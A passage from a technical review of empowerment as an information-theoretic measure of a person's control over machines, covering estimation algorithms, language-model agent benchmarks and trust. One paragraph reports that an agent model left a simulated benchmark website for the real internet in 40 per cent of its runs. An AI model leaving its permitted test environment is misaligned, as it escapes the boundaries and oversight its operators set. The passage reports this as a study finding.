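Empowerment also depends on the state the agent starts from. Capdepuy illustrates this with an agent on a line of three cells. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it senses its position. From the middle it can reach all three cells, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. From either end it can reach only two, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

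Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at either end. If it knows which end it is at, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't, each of its actions could lead to either of two cells, and the capacity of the averaged table is 0.58 bits. An analyst who combines data from many starting states into one table calculates the lower figure, perhaps without intending to, and so underestimates the empowerment of a person who can see where the arm is.

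The loss can be total, as it was with the unlabelled buttons. If a mode switch that reverses the joystick is equally likely to be on or off, an operator who does not know its setting has 0 bits of empowerment, and adding a lamp that shows the setting raises this to 1 bit. Capdepuy counts any such information that the agent has before it acts as context.

A context can come from memory or past behaviour as well as from a lamp. An agent on the three-cell line that has moved left twice must be at the left end, so it has 1 bit of empowerment even if it could not tell where it started. Capdepuy also describes an experiment by Klyubin with an AIBO robot dog, which could move its head up or down and measure the distance to whatever was in front of it, which was sometimes a book. Klyubin evolved a small program that processed the robot's record of movements and readings to maximise the robot's empowerment.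 The evolved program could detect whether the book was there, about 1 bit of information, because the book changed how head movements affected the readings.

### The machine's own decisions

Many machines do more than carry out commands. An arm might slow down near people, correct a shaky hand or refuse a movement, and the person's table has to include this behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include it by averaging over the machine's actions. If the machine takes action $a_r$ with probability $\pi_r(a_r\mid s)$ in state s, the person's channel for one step is

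$$p(s'\mid s,a_h)=\sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r)$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and s′ is the next state. The capacity of this channel is the person's empowerment given that the machine behaves in this way.

Suppose an assistant in the arm always lets the operator move it left, but half the time, at random, blocks a move to the right and sends the arm left instead. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits. If a lamp shows in advance whether the assistant will block a move to the right, her empowerment is 0 bits when it will and 1 bit when it won't. The average is 0.5 bits, so the lamp increases her empowerment even though the assistant blocks her just as often.

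Leaving out the machine's policy, or replacing it with the most helpful one the machine could follow, would give 1 bit in this example and overstate what the operator can do. An empowerment figure is also valid only while the policy stays the same. A software update could change her empowerment without altering anything she can see or touch, and an analyst would then have to measure it again.

### Fixed plans and reactions

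Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, each action may depend on what the agent has seen so far. The difference matters for an operator who watches her screen. Suppose a jolt knocks the arm left or right at random, and she can then leave it there or move it to the other side. If she has to decide before the jolt, the arm is equally likely to end up on either side whatever she chooses, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she can wait to see where the arm goes, she can choose which side it ends up on, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

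Seeing the jolt is feedback, which Capdepuy distinguishes from context because it arrives while the agent is acting. It also causes a difficulty with the measurement. Imagine an arm that drifts left or right at random at every step and ignores the joystick, while the operator pushes whichever way it has just drifted. Her pushes match its movements, so over two steps the mutual information between the two sequences is 1 bit, but all of that information flows from the arm to her. Directed information, which the engineer James Massey introduced in 1990, removes it by asking at each step only what her actions so far add to the prediction of the next state:

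$$I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi\mid s)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1},s)$$

Here ξ is the sequence of states $S_1$ to $S_T$ that follows the starting state s. The sum is zero for the drifting arm. Directed information and mutual information are equal when there is no feedback.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a person's empowerment as the maximum of this quantity over all ways of reacting. This maximum is at least as large as the open-loop value, since a fixed plan is one way of behaving, and at least as large as the value based on the final state, since the final state is part of the sequence. It can be larger even when the world is deterministic. Over two steps, the agent on the infinite grid has 3.70 bits if only its final cell counts, and 4.64 bits if each of its twenty-five routes counts separately.

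Feedback also affects the limit that a machine places on its user's empowerment. If an arm had its own controller that could sense the jolt and correct for it, the operator could choose a side beforehand and still get it every time. She would have 1 bit of empowerment, even though motor commands fixed in advance would carry no information. For a machine that reacts to its own sensors, the limit is its closed-loop capacity, by a theorem of Massey's that extends the data-processing bound to channels with feedback.

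In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would make the calculation much harder. Two of them later helped to build scenarios in which it makes a large difference. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, propose a closed-loop measure that looks at the final reading only:

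$$\mathfrak{E}_{\mathrm{PR}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\,I(S_{T+1};\,S_1,\dots,S_T,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0)$$

The maximum is over policies π that choose each action based on all earlier actions and readings. When the actions alone determine what happens, process empowerment equals the open-loop value.

The main example is a windy bridge on a grid. The bridge is three cells long, has water on both sides and leads to a large open area. At each step, the wind may move the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose, and an agent that lands in the water can do nothing more. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because most fixed plans end in the water, so an agent that always moves to the cell with the highest open-loop empowerment stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises all the way across because an agent that can see where the wind has blown it can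 correct its course. With a 30 per cent chance of wind, process empowerment averaged 2.49 nats, or about 3.6 bits, over all cells. Both measures fall as the wind gets stronger, but open-loop empowerment falls faster.

Tiomkin and colleagues also mixed moves that raise empowerment with the moves of a simple planner that was not designed for the conditions. In a hallway, the planner always pushed the agent to the right, into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guided the agent round it, but when random disturbances affected 20 per cent of steps or more, only process empowerment did. On a circular racetrack where the planner sometimes pushed the agent off the road, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely at 25 per cent noise, while process empowerment still worked. All three tests used small simulated grids and compared the measures as guides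 for an agent's behaviour. They did not test whether either measure accurately quantifies a person's control.

A closed-loop figure is more realistic for a person who watches the machine as it works. An operator whose video arrives only after the arm has finished moving cannot react, so the open-loop figure is right for her. Using the open-loop figure for somebody who can react understates their capability, most of all when the task is delicate and disturbances are common.

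Process empowerment can err in the other direction and overstate control, because it counts the intermediate readings as well as the actions as predictors of the final reading. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that this lets random events in the environment contribute to the value. Suppose the joystick is unplugged, and a jolt knocks the arm left or right at random and it stays there. The reading just after the jolt predicts the final reading perfectly, so the formula gives 1 bit to an operator who has no control at all. A purer version would count only the effect of the actions while still letting them depend on the readings, but Tiomkin and colleagues do not yet have a comparable algorithm for it. Directed information gives 0 bits for the unplugged joystick, so it is the safer choice for an analyst measuring how much control a person has.

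## Calculating empowerment

The analyst first chooses the actions, sensors, horizon and starting state, then sets out the table of probabilities with one row for each sequence of actions and one column for each outcome. The operator's empowerment is the capacity of this table. The analyst can calculate the capacity of a small table in a few lines of arithmetic, but can only estimate it for many real machines.

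### Worlds without chance

When outcomes don't depend on chance, as on the open grid, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes. Salge and colleagues derive this by writing mutual information as the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Without chance, the action determines the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one action sequence for each outcome and using these sequences equally often.

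If only the final reading counts, the analyst can list the states the agent could be in, apply every action to each of them, delete the duplicates and repeat, instead of trying every sequence. On the open grid with five moves, ten steps allow 9,765,625 sequences, which end in only 221 cells, so empowerment is 7.79 bits. Finding these cells this way takes 3,350 single moves. The shortcut fails when the results depend on chance, or when the outcome is the whole route, because two routes to the same cell then count separately.

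### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Suppose the operator can leave a gate alone, in which case it stays shut, or press a button that opens it half the time. There are two outcomes, but her empowerment is less than 1 bit, because a shut gate does not reveal whether she pressed. If she presses half the time, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. To find the maximum, analysts use an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972:

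1. Give every action a probability p(a) above zero, usually the same for all.
2. Calculate the overall probability of each outcome, $p(s)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(s\mid a)$.
3. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from the overall ones:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

4. Multiply each p(a) by $2^{d(a)}$, then divide them all by their total so that they add up to 1.
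5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the answer is accurate enough.

The quantity d(a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Its average over the actions, weighted by p(a), is the mutual information.

If pressing and leaving the gate alone are equally likely, the gate is shut three-quarters of the time. For leaving it alone, d is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. For pressing, d is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.208 bits. Step 4 turns the two probabilities of 0.5 into 0.667 for leaving and 0.577 for pressing. Their total is 1.244, so the new probability of pressing is 0.577/1.244, or 0.464. Further updates bring it down towards 0.4, where the mutual information reaches the capacity, log₂ 1.25, or about 0.322 bits.

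| Updates | Probability of pressing | Mutual information (lower bound) | Largest d (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.3219 | 0.3228 |

The capacity always lies between the two right-hand columns. The mutual information is a lower bound because capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. The upper bound comes from a second description of capacity:

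$$C=\min_{r(s)}\;\max_a\; \sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{r(s)}$$

Here r is any distribution over outcomes, and capacity is the smallest radius, measured by divergence, of a ball that contains every action's outcome distribution. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a version of this for agents that react as they go. Since capacity is the minimum over r, any r gives an upper bound on it. For the gate, an r with 80 per cent shut and 20 per cent open gives a divergence of 0.322 bits for both actions, which confirms the answer without iteration.

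After ten updates the bounds are less than 0.001 bits apart, and an analyst who needs no more accuracy can stop. Jung et al. and Salge et al. stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimate hardly changes between rounds. That usually works, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. As Salge et al. note, Step 4 can never raise a probability of zero, so a search that starts with no chance of pressing stays at 0 bits. Because its estimate never changes, the second stopping rule would accept it. The upper bound, however, is infinite, because pressing could open a gate that, under r, is always shut.

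The logarithm in step 3 and the power in step 4 must have the same base. The survey by Salge and colleagues uses base-2 logarithms by convention but prints the update with the natural exponential. Combining the two gives 0.448 instead of 0.464 after the first update. The gate still ends up at 0.4, but the intermediate values differ from those in a correct run.

### Why long horizons cost so much

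When outcomes are partly random, two action sequences that usually lead to the same state may reach it with different probabilities, so the algorithm needs a row for each. With |A| actions and n steps, the table has |A|ⁿ rows, so each extra step multiplies its size by |A|, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* points out. It also notes that every starting state is a separate problem. Unlike many planning methods, this calculation cannot reuse results from neighbouring states.

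The number of options grows further still if the agent can react to what it observes. Over three steps, an operator with two actions and a screen with two possible readings has 8 fixed plans, but 128 rules for choosing each action from what she has seen so far. Directed information covers such rules, and versions of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm exist for it, but they have the same problem with long horizons.

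### Sampling continuous outcomes

A robot arm's position is a continuous quantity, so the table would need infinitely many columns and the sum in d(a) becomes an integral. Jung and colleagues replace the integral with an average over M random samples $s_1,\dots,s_M$ of the outcome of each action sequence:

$$d(a)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{p(s_j\mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s_j\mid b)}$$

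The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Sampling errors can push the result above or below the true value, so it is not a bound, but more samples make it more accurate. Sampling does not help with long horizons, because each iteration compares every sequence with the samples from every other, and the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. Five actions over five steps give 3,125 sequences. With 100 samples each, one iteration takes nearly a billion comparisons for a single state, and a sixth step multiplies that by 25.

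The method also needs a formula for p(s|a). Jung and colleagues learn one from observed moves using Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that predicts a value and its uncertainty. To look several steps ahead, they predict one step, take the mean as if it were certain, and predict the next step from there. They acknowledge that this understates the variance. That inflates empowerment, because different actions look easier to tell apart than they are. They consider the error negligible over their horizons of three to five steps.

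Continuous worlds also need some noise. In a world without any, even a hair's breadth between two positions counts as a difference, and every state gets the same maximal score. Jung and colleagues add a little noise to simulated machines for this reason, and interpret it as the limited resolution of a sensor or motor. *C-STEP* (2026) shows how the result depends on it. For a single real-valued reading with Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε, the capacity in nats is

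$$C\approx\max_{p(a)} h(S')-\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

where h is differential entropy, a measure of how widely a continuous quantity is spread. Halving ε adds 1 bit, even though the machine is the same. Figures in bits for a continuous machine are therefore comparable only if the analyst used the same noise for both, and preferably the noise of the operator's real screen.

### Gaussian channels and water-filling

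The most common shortcut for long horizons treats the machine as approximately linear. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, describe the standard version before proposing a change to it. The whole series of commands becomes one vector u, and the final state is

$$x_T\approx \bar{x}+F\,u+\text{noise}$$

where x̄ is where the machine ends up with no commands, and F contains the derivatives of the final state with respect to each command. F splits into independent directions, each with a gain g, the square of how strongly commands move the machine that way relative to the noise. If the operator has a limited amount of effort P, which means the total variance of her commands, the capacity is

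$$C=\sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+g_iP_i),\qquad P_i=\max\!\left(0,\;\nu-\tfrac1{g_i}\right),\qquad \sum_i P_i=P$$

This is called water-filling because ν acts like the level of water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. Suppose the arm moves easily from side to side, with a gain of 4, and stiffly up and down, with a gain of 1. With 3 units of effort, ν is 2.125, so 1.875 units go to the easy direction and 1.125 to the stiff one, and the capacity is 2.09 bits. With half a unit, all the effort goes to the easy direction, and the capacity is 0.79 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* first multiplies F by a sensor matrix, so that only movements the agent can sense count.

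The amount of computation no longer grows exponentially, because the commands form one vector instead of a list of alternatives. The estimate is exact for a linear machine with Gaussian noise, but for other machines it can be too low or too high. If the joystick has a dead zone in the middle, small pushes do nothing, so F is zero and the estimate is 0 bits, even though a firm push moves the arm. If the arm soon hits a stop, the linear model predicts positions beyond the stop, so the estimate is too high.

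Chung and colleagues' estimator lets the commands vary around any planned series of commands, instead of only around zero. It looks for the plan with the highest capacity. With the dead-zone joystick, it could plan a firm push and find that variations around that push affect the arm. The estimator uses only first derivatives and works with ordinary planning software, whereas the standard controller needs second derivatives. In simulation, a one-legged hopping robot using the estimator got up after a fall and settled in a crouch, which scored higher than standing straight. The standard controller failed. These controller tests don't show how close the estimator's values are to the true capacity.

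Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, also assume Gaussians, but allow a curved relation between command and outcome. A neural network predicts the mean and variance of the outcome for each action, and a second Gaussian stands in for the overall spread of outcomes. The divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula, so they need no sampling:

$$D=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

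The first Gaussian, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, describes the outcome of one action, and the second describes the overall spread. In a test of the method on a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum was balanced upright.

For a given way of choosing actions, using the second Gaussian can only raise the estimate, because the true overall distribution gives the smallest value, which is the mutual information. The error can be large. Suppose an arm always snaps to one of two positions, each ten standard deviations of noise from the middle. The operator has 1 bit of empowerment, but a single Gaussian wide enough to cover both positions gives 3.33 bits. Restricting the actions to a Gaussian as well can lower the estimate, so the final figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on capacity.

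### Learned decoders

Another approach asks how well somebody could guess the action from its result. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound

$$I(A;S')\;\ge\;H(A)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S')\right]$$

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before the result is known. The decoder q is a neural network that takes the starting state and the result as input and gives a probability for each sequence of actions. The bound equals the true value if these probabilities are correct and lies below it otherwise.

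Suppose the operator presses the gate's button 40 per cent of the time. An ideal decoder would assign a 100 per cent chance that she pressed it if the gate is open, and a 25 per cent chance if it is shut. The bound is then 0.322 bits, equal to the capacity. If the decoder instead assigned a 50 per cent chance when the gate is shut, the bound would fall to 0.171 bits. If it assigned 50 per cent in both cases, the bound would be −0.029 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so this value shows that the decoder has learnt nothing useful.

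Training alternates between the decoder and the actions. First, the decoder learns from recorded experience which actions led to which results. Then the agent shifts towards action sequences that the decoder can recover from their results. With a perfect decoder and no further restrictions, this procedure is the same as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. But the network needs only examples, not a table of probabilities, and can work from camera images.

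Two practical steps weaken the lower-bound guarantee. Mohamed and Rezende limit the entropy of the actions, because the maximisation can otherwise drive the variances to infinity, and this changes the weight of H(A) in the formula. They also train a second network to estimate the value directly from the state, which is fast, but the estimate can be too high or too low. An analyst who wants a safe lower bound should use the trained decoder to evaluate the original formula on new data, because a decoder can score well on its training data by memorising the answers.

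### Contrastive estimates

A contrastive estimator learns to match actions with results instead of reconstructing them. A network gives a score f(a, s) for how well an action and a later reading belong together. It trains on batches of K pairs by picking out the reading that really followed each action:

$$I(A;S')\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{e^{f(a_i,s_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a_i,s_j)}}\right]$$

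This is also a lower bound, and it cannot exceed log₂ K. With batches of 256, an operator with 10 bits of influence would appear to have at most 8.

Both this bound and the decoder's apply to the mutual information under whatever behaviour produced the data. They approach capacity only if training also changes that behaviour. Methods that teach robots skills change it by giving the policy a random label and rewarding it when the label can be recovered from the result. They can draw the labels equally often and still avoid the problem of the hundred buttons because, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows, several labels can stand for the same behaviour. For the gate, five equally frequent labels would be enough if two meant "press" and three meant "leave it alone".

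Massari, Biehl and colleagues use a simpler comparison in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). They train one network to predict the next reading from the current one, and another to predict it from the current reading and the action. The difference between the two losses estimates how much the action helps. A poorly trained first network makes the action look more informative than it is, so the difference is not a bound. They connect the difference to empowerment through three assumptions, including that both losses are about equally close to their ideal values. Used as a reward, the difference helped an agent learn faster than a standard method did in two small grid worlds, but not in a third.

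### Counting or spreading reachable states

With N possible outcomes, empowerment is at most log₂ N bits, even when chance plays a part, because no channel can carry more than that to N outcomes. For the gate, this upper bound is 1 bit, about three times the true value. The logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about with certainty gives a lower bound. The operator can guarantee only a shut gate, so the lower bound is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

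A related stand-in is the entropy of the future state, which measures how evenly the agent spreads over many states. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* writes mutual information as

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

where the second term is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Leaving it out always gives a value at least as high as the mutual information under the same behaviour, and the maximum over all behaviours is an upper bound on capacity. The entropy of one particular behaviour is no bound on capacity, because another behaviour might spread further. A lamp that flickers at random regardless of the operator has an entropy of 1 bit, though she has no influence over it.

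*C-STEP* uses differential entropy in this way for vehicles and other moving agents that it treats as deterministic. If the noise is small and the same everywhere, the omitted term is a constant, so the entropy ranks states in the same order as capacity would. However, the entropy is not the number of bits the agent can control, and it can be negative.

### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, such as the contents of a web page, and chooses actions such as clicks or searches. Nobody can list all the pages it might see. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore built a contrastive estimator for such agents, called EELMA. It estimates what they call effective empowerment:

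$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the agent's actual behaviour, $a_t$ its action in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ a state some random number of steps later. EELMA uses a pretrained language model to convert the texts into lists of numbers, and trains two scores. One measures how well a later text fits the current text and action together, and the other how well it fits the current text alone. The estimate is the average difference between the two. Each score is trained on a lower bound, but their difference is not a bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain.

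They first tested EELMA on two games for which they could calculate empowerment directly by counting. In one, the agent moved around a grid with boxes, and in the other it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct counts was between 0.80 and 0.94. Direct counting failed when they described the same position in varying words, because it treated every new phrase as a new state. Its typical error on the grid was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

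Song and colleagues then compared the estimate with task success. In the games, removing the prompt's instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered both reward and effective empowerment. On the grid, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. They also tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. In three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, an online shop, they were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had a correlation of 0.16.

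One exception was the model Qwen, which did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high effective empowerment because it left the simulated site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs. Another came from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Larger models had higher empowerment scores on its airline tasks, as expected, but smaller models scored higher on its retail tasks, which the models almost never completed. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, and this counted as influence.

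These estimates measure realised influence rather than capacity, which is the maximum influence the agent could have. Capacity would not fall if somebody changed the agent's instructions, because the website would still respond to every click in the same way. Song and colleagues also calculated capacity for the games, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and found that effective empowerment fell further below it as they added boxes or disks. An analyst needs both figures to distinguish a lack of options from a failure to use them.

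The figure for logged behaviour also depends on the goals in the log. Song and colleagues used many different goals to get varied behaviour, and a log with a single goal would have given lower figures for the same agent.

When goals vary, the estimator can overstate an action's influence. Suppose an agent looking for a printer writes "printers" in a private note and later opens the printer page. The note has no effect on the website, but it predicts the page because both follow from the goal, so the estimator would count it as influence. This matters less for an agent's behaviour as a whole, because something it did must have opened the page. It matters more when the estimator is used to pick out important single actions, as Song and colleagues do with logins. In their results, entering a valid username or password averaged 0.268 bits and invalid attempts averaged −0.094 bits. The difference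 is plausible, since a login gives access to many pages, but only an experiment that changed the action and kept the goal fixed could show how much of the figure the login itself caused.

The same limits apply when designers train assisting machines on estimates of this kind, because those estimates also come from what people did.

### Errors and their signs

Many mistakes leave a trace that the analyst can look for:

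| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Natural logarithms reported as bits | A switch with two reliable outcomes scores 0.69 instead of 1 |
| Equal frequencies used in place of capacity | Adding a second button that does the same as the first changes the figure |
| Search stopped too early, or started with a zero | The upper bound stays well above the lower one |
| No noise in a continuous world | Every state scores log₂ of the number of action sequences |
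| Linear model used beyond its range | The model predicts positions the machine cannot reach, or no movement where a firm push causes some |
| Variance understated over several steps | Real outcomes fall outside the predicted range too often |
| Weak decoder or biased contrastive score | The estimate is negative |
| Memorised training data | The estimate drops on new data |
| Contrastive batches too small | The estimate is close to log₂ K and rises with K |

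An empowerment figure is also wrong if it is above log₂ of the number of outcomes or, when the agent cannot react, above log₂ of the number of action sequences.

An analyst who fills in the table from too few trials will overestimate empowerment on average, and the resulting figure will look normal. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time and two buttons have no effect on it, so the true empowerment is zero. If the analyst presses each button twice, there is a five in eight chance that the lamp comes on more often for one button than for the other, which makes the calculated empowerment greater than zero. There is a one in eight chance that it comes out as a full bit. Averaging the results of many such experiments does not remove the error, because capacity is a convex function of the table and random errors in the table therefore raise it on average.

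To check for this, the analyst can shuffle the records so that each outcome is paired with a randomly chosen action, then repeat the calculation. Any empowerment that remains is an artefact of the method, and a real result should be clearly higher. However, shuffling also removes any link between pushes and outcomes that arises only because the operator follows the arm's drift. This check therefore cannot detect that error, and the analyst needs the test with randomly chosen pushes.

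## Trust and vulnerability when a machine extends a person

An operator may have 3 bits of empowerment through a robot arm and still leave it switched off because she does not trust it. Another may rely on hers so heavily that she could no longer do the job without it. Schoeller and colleagues try to account for both in *Trust as Extended Control*. They explain trust as a sense of control over the extended agent and suggest that empowerment can describe how vulnerable the person is. The paper reviews earlier research and proposes a theory, but it contains no experiment and no calculation of anyone's empowerment.

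### From a sense of agency to trust

The argument starts from the sense of agency, which people have over their own movements when the results match the brain's predictions. People can extend their control to a machine, but only if they have learnt to predict what it will do. On her first day, the operator has to think about the joystick because she does not know how far a short push will swing the arm. After some weeks, she thinks only about the cup. She had to see the results of her pushes to learn this, so Schoeller and colleagues argue that people need feedback to extend their control to a machine.

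Trust, in this account, is the precision of her beliefs about how the machine will respond to her actions. Schoeller and colleagues call it a sense of "virtual control". It lets her plan further ahead. Suppose each move of the arm has a 99 per cent chance of going as she predicts, and she cannot correct errors on the way. A plan of up to 68 moves then has a better than even chance of going exactly as predicted. At 80 per cent per move, the limit is three moves.

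Someone who distrusts a machine can make only short plans with it and cannot tell which plan is best. The theory predicts that people find this stressful and go back to methods they already know. In this theory, people feel good when prediction errors shrink faster than they expected, and bad when errors unexpectedly grow. Schoeller and colleagues use this to explain earlier findings that positive feelings increase trust and negative feelings reduce it.

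A person has many beliefs about a machine, each with its own precision. The operator may know exactly where the arm goes when she pushes, but see a picture too blurred to tell whether it got there. Schoeller and colleagues think trust most likely corresponds to the precision of beliefs about what follows each action. They concede that the relevant beliefs might instead be about how the world produces sensations, or about which plans to consider, and suggest settling the question by fitting models to people's choices.

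### Ability, benevolence and the older definitions

People organise their actions in levels. In the paper's example, somebody presses keys to write a paragraph, and writes the paragraph to get an article published. The robot arm similarly turns its gripper to lift a cup, and lifts the cup to clear the table. Schoeller and colleagues use these levels to reinterpret ability and benevolence, two parts of trust that they take from work by Muir and by Mayer and colleagues in the 1990s. Ability concerns whether the arm's low-level movements are good enough for the task, while benevolence depends on whether the high-level goals behind them match the person's own. Schoeller and colleagues describe trust as a trade-off between the two, which is misleading because they also say that a reliable system has a lot of both.

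This gives benevolence a meaning for machines that have no feelings. An arm that skilfully stacks cups for the operator's rival has ability but no benevolence towards the operator. Schoeller and colleagues add that people infer shared goals from shared behaviour, which may be why they more readily accept machines that mimic them. That inference can be wrong, because a designer can program a robot to copy its user's behaviour without giving it the user's goals.

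The theory also has to fit definitions researchers were already using. In their 2004 review of research on trust in automation, Lee and See sorted these into three kinds. Some define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability, some as vulnerability itself, and some as an estimate of how likely an event is. For the operator, these would be her decision to let the arm carry a glass, her exposure to loss while the arm carries it, and her estimate of the chance that it will arrive whole. Precision is closest to the estimate. The three can differ, since she may think the glass very likely to arrive whole and still carry it herself.

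Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of research on trust in technology, listed seven attributes that Schoeller and colleagues adopt as the standard definition:

| Sheridan's item | What it could mean for the robot arm |
|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | It seldom makes errors |
| Usefulness | It does the most important jobs at an acceptable cost |
| Robustness | It copes with cups of different shapes |
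| Understandability | The operator can see how and why it does what it does |
| Explication of intent | It shows where it will move next |
| Familiarity | She has used it before |
| Dependence | She needs it more than other ways of doing the job |

Reliability, usefulness and robustness mostly concern the arm's ability, while understandability and explication of intent help her judge its goals. Dependence instead describes her alternatives, and it can be high even for an arm she has good reason to distrust.

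### From predictability to faith

Schoeller and colleagues base their account of how trust grows on a 1985 study of close relationships by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. Partners first learn to predict each other, then find each other dependable, and finally come to have faith in each other. An early study of operators adapting to new technology described a similar progression, from trial and error through understanding to certainty. Our operator might spend her first weeks checking whether the arm does the same thing each time. Later she might count on it for her daily work, and eventually stop checking.

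The paper equates faith with overreliance and suggests boredom as a sign of it. But if the arm is dependable, she may be right to stop checking. Suppose she starts with no opinion about the arm's reliability, so that every daily success rate seems equally likely to her. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n faultless days in a row, the chance of a fault on the next day is 1/(n+2). After 98 faultless days it is 1 per cent, and treating it as zero makes little difference to what she does tomorrow. Over the next 365 days, however, the same assumptions give a 79 per cent chance of at least one fault, so it would be a mistake to throw away the hand tools out of faith in the arm.

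Whether she trusts the arm too much therefore depends on the arm as well as on her. Sheridan plotted people's trust in a system against its actual trustworthiness. Trust in a trustworthy system is justified, and so is distrust of an untrustworthy one. Calibration fails when people blindly trust an untrustworthy system, which leads to misuse and can reduce safety, or distrust a trustworthy one, which leads to disuse and reduces productivity.

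Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, turn calibration into an equation. They define trust relative to a "contract", a standard that the person expects the machine's work to meet. The person considers several models M of how the machine might work and gives each a probability. The believed chance that the machine will meet the contract C is then

$$P(C)=\sum_{M}P(C\mid M)\,P(M)$$

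and trust rises with this chance. Trust is at the appropriate level when P(C) equals the machine's actual chance of meeting the contract.

Whether an operator's trust is well calibrated depends on how narrowly the analyst defines the contract. Suppose the arm never drops plastic cups and always drops glass ones, and nine cups in ten are plastic. An operator who gives every cup a 90 per cent chance of arriving is calibrated over the whole day, but she trusts the arm slightly too little with plastic and far too much with glass.

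### Precise beliefs without control

If trust is a sense of control, it should be related to empowerment, which measures control. Suppose the arm has eight buttons, and each sends the gripper to a different place. The table compares five situations. The second column gives the operator's uncertainty about where the gripper will be after she presses a given button. The last two columns give her empowerment over one press, calculated from the true probabilities and from her beliefs, respectively. All figures are in bits.

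| Situation | Uncertainty after a press | True empowerment | Believed empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm works and the buttons have labels | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The arm works but the labels are missing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The arm works but she is sure it is dead | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The arm is dead and she knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm is dead but she is sure it works | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Her beliefs are perfectly precise in every row except the one with the missing labels. If trust were only precision, she would fully trust an arm that she knew to be dead. She would also fully trust an arm that she wrongly believed to be dead, although leaving a working arm unused is clearly disuse. In the row with the missing labels the mismatch is reversed, because she has full true empowerment but her beliefs have no precision.

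Imprecise beliefs limit her believed empowerment. If there are N possible outcomes and she has at least h bits of uncertainty about the result of every action, her believed empowerment is at most log₂ N − h. For example, if she could only narrow each button down to two places, she would believe she had at most 2 bits of empowerment. She therefore needs precise beliefs to feel she has all the control the arm could offer, but precise beliefs do not guarantee that she has any control.

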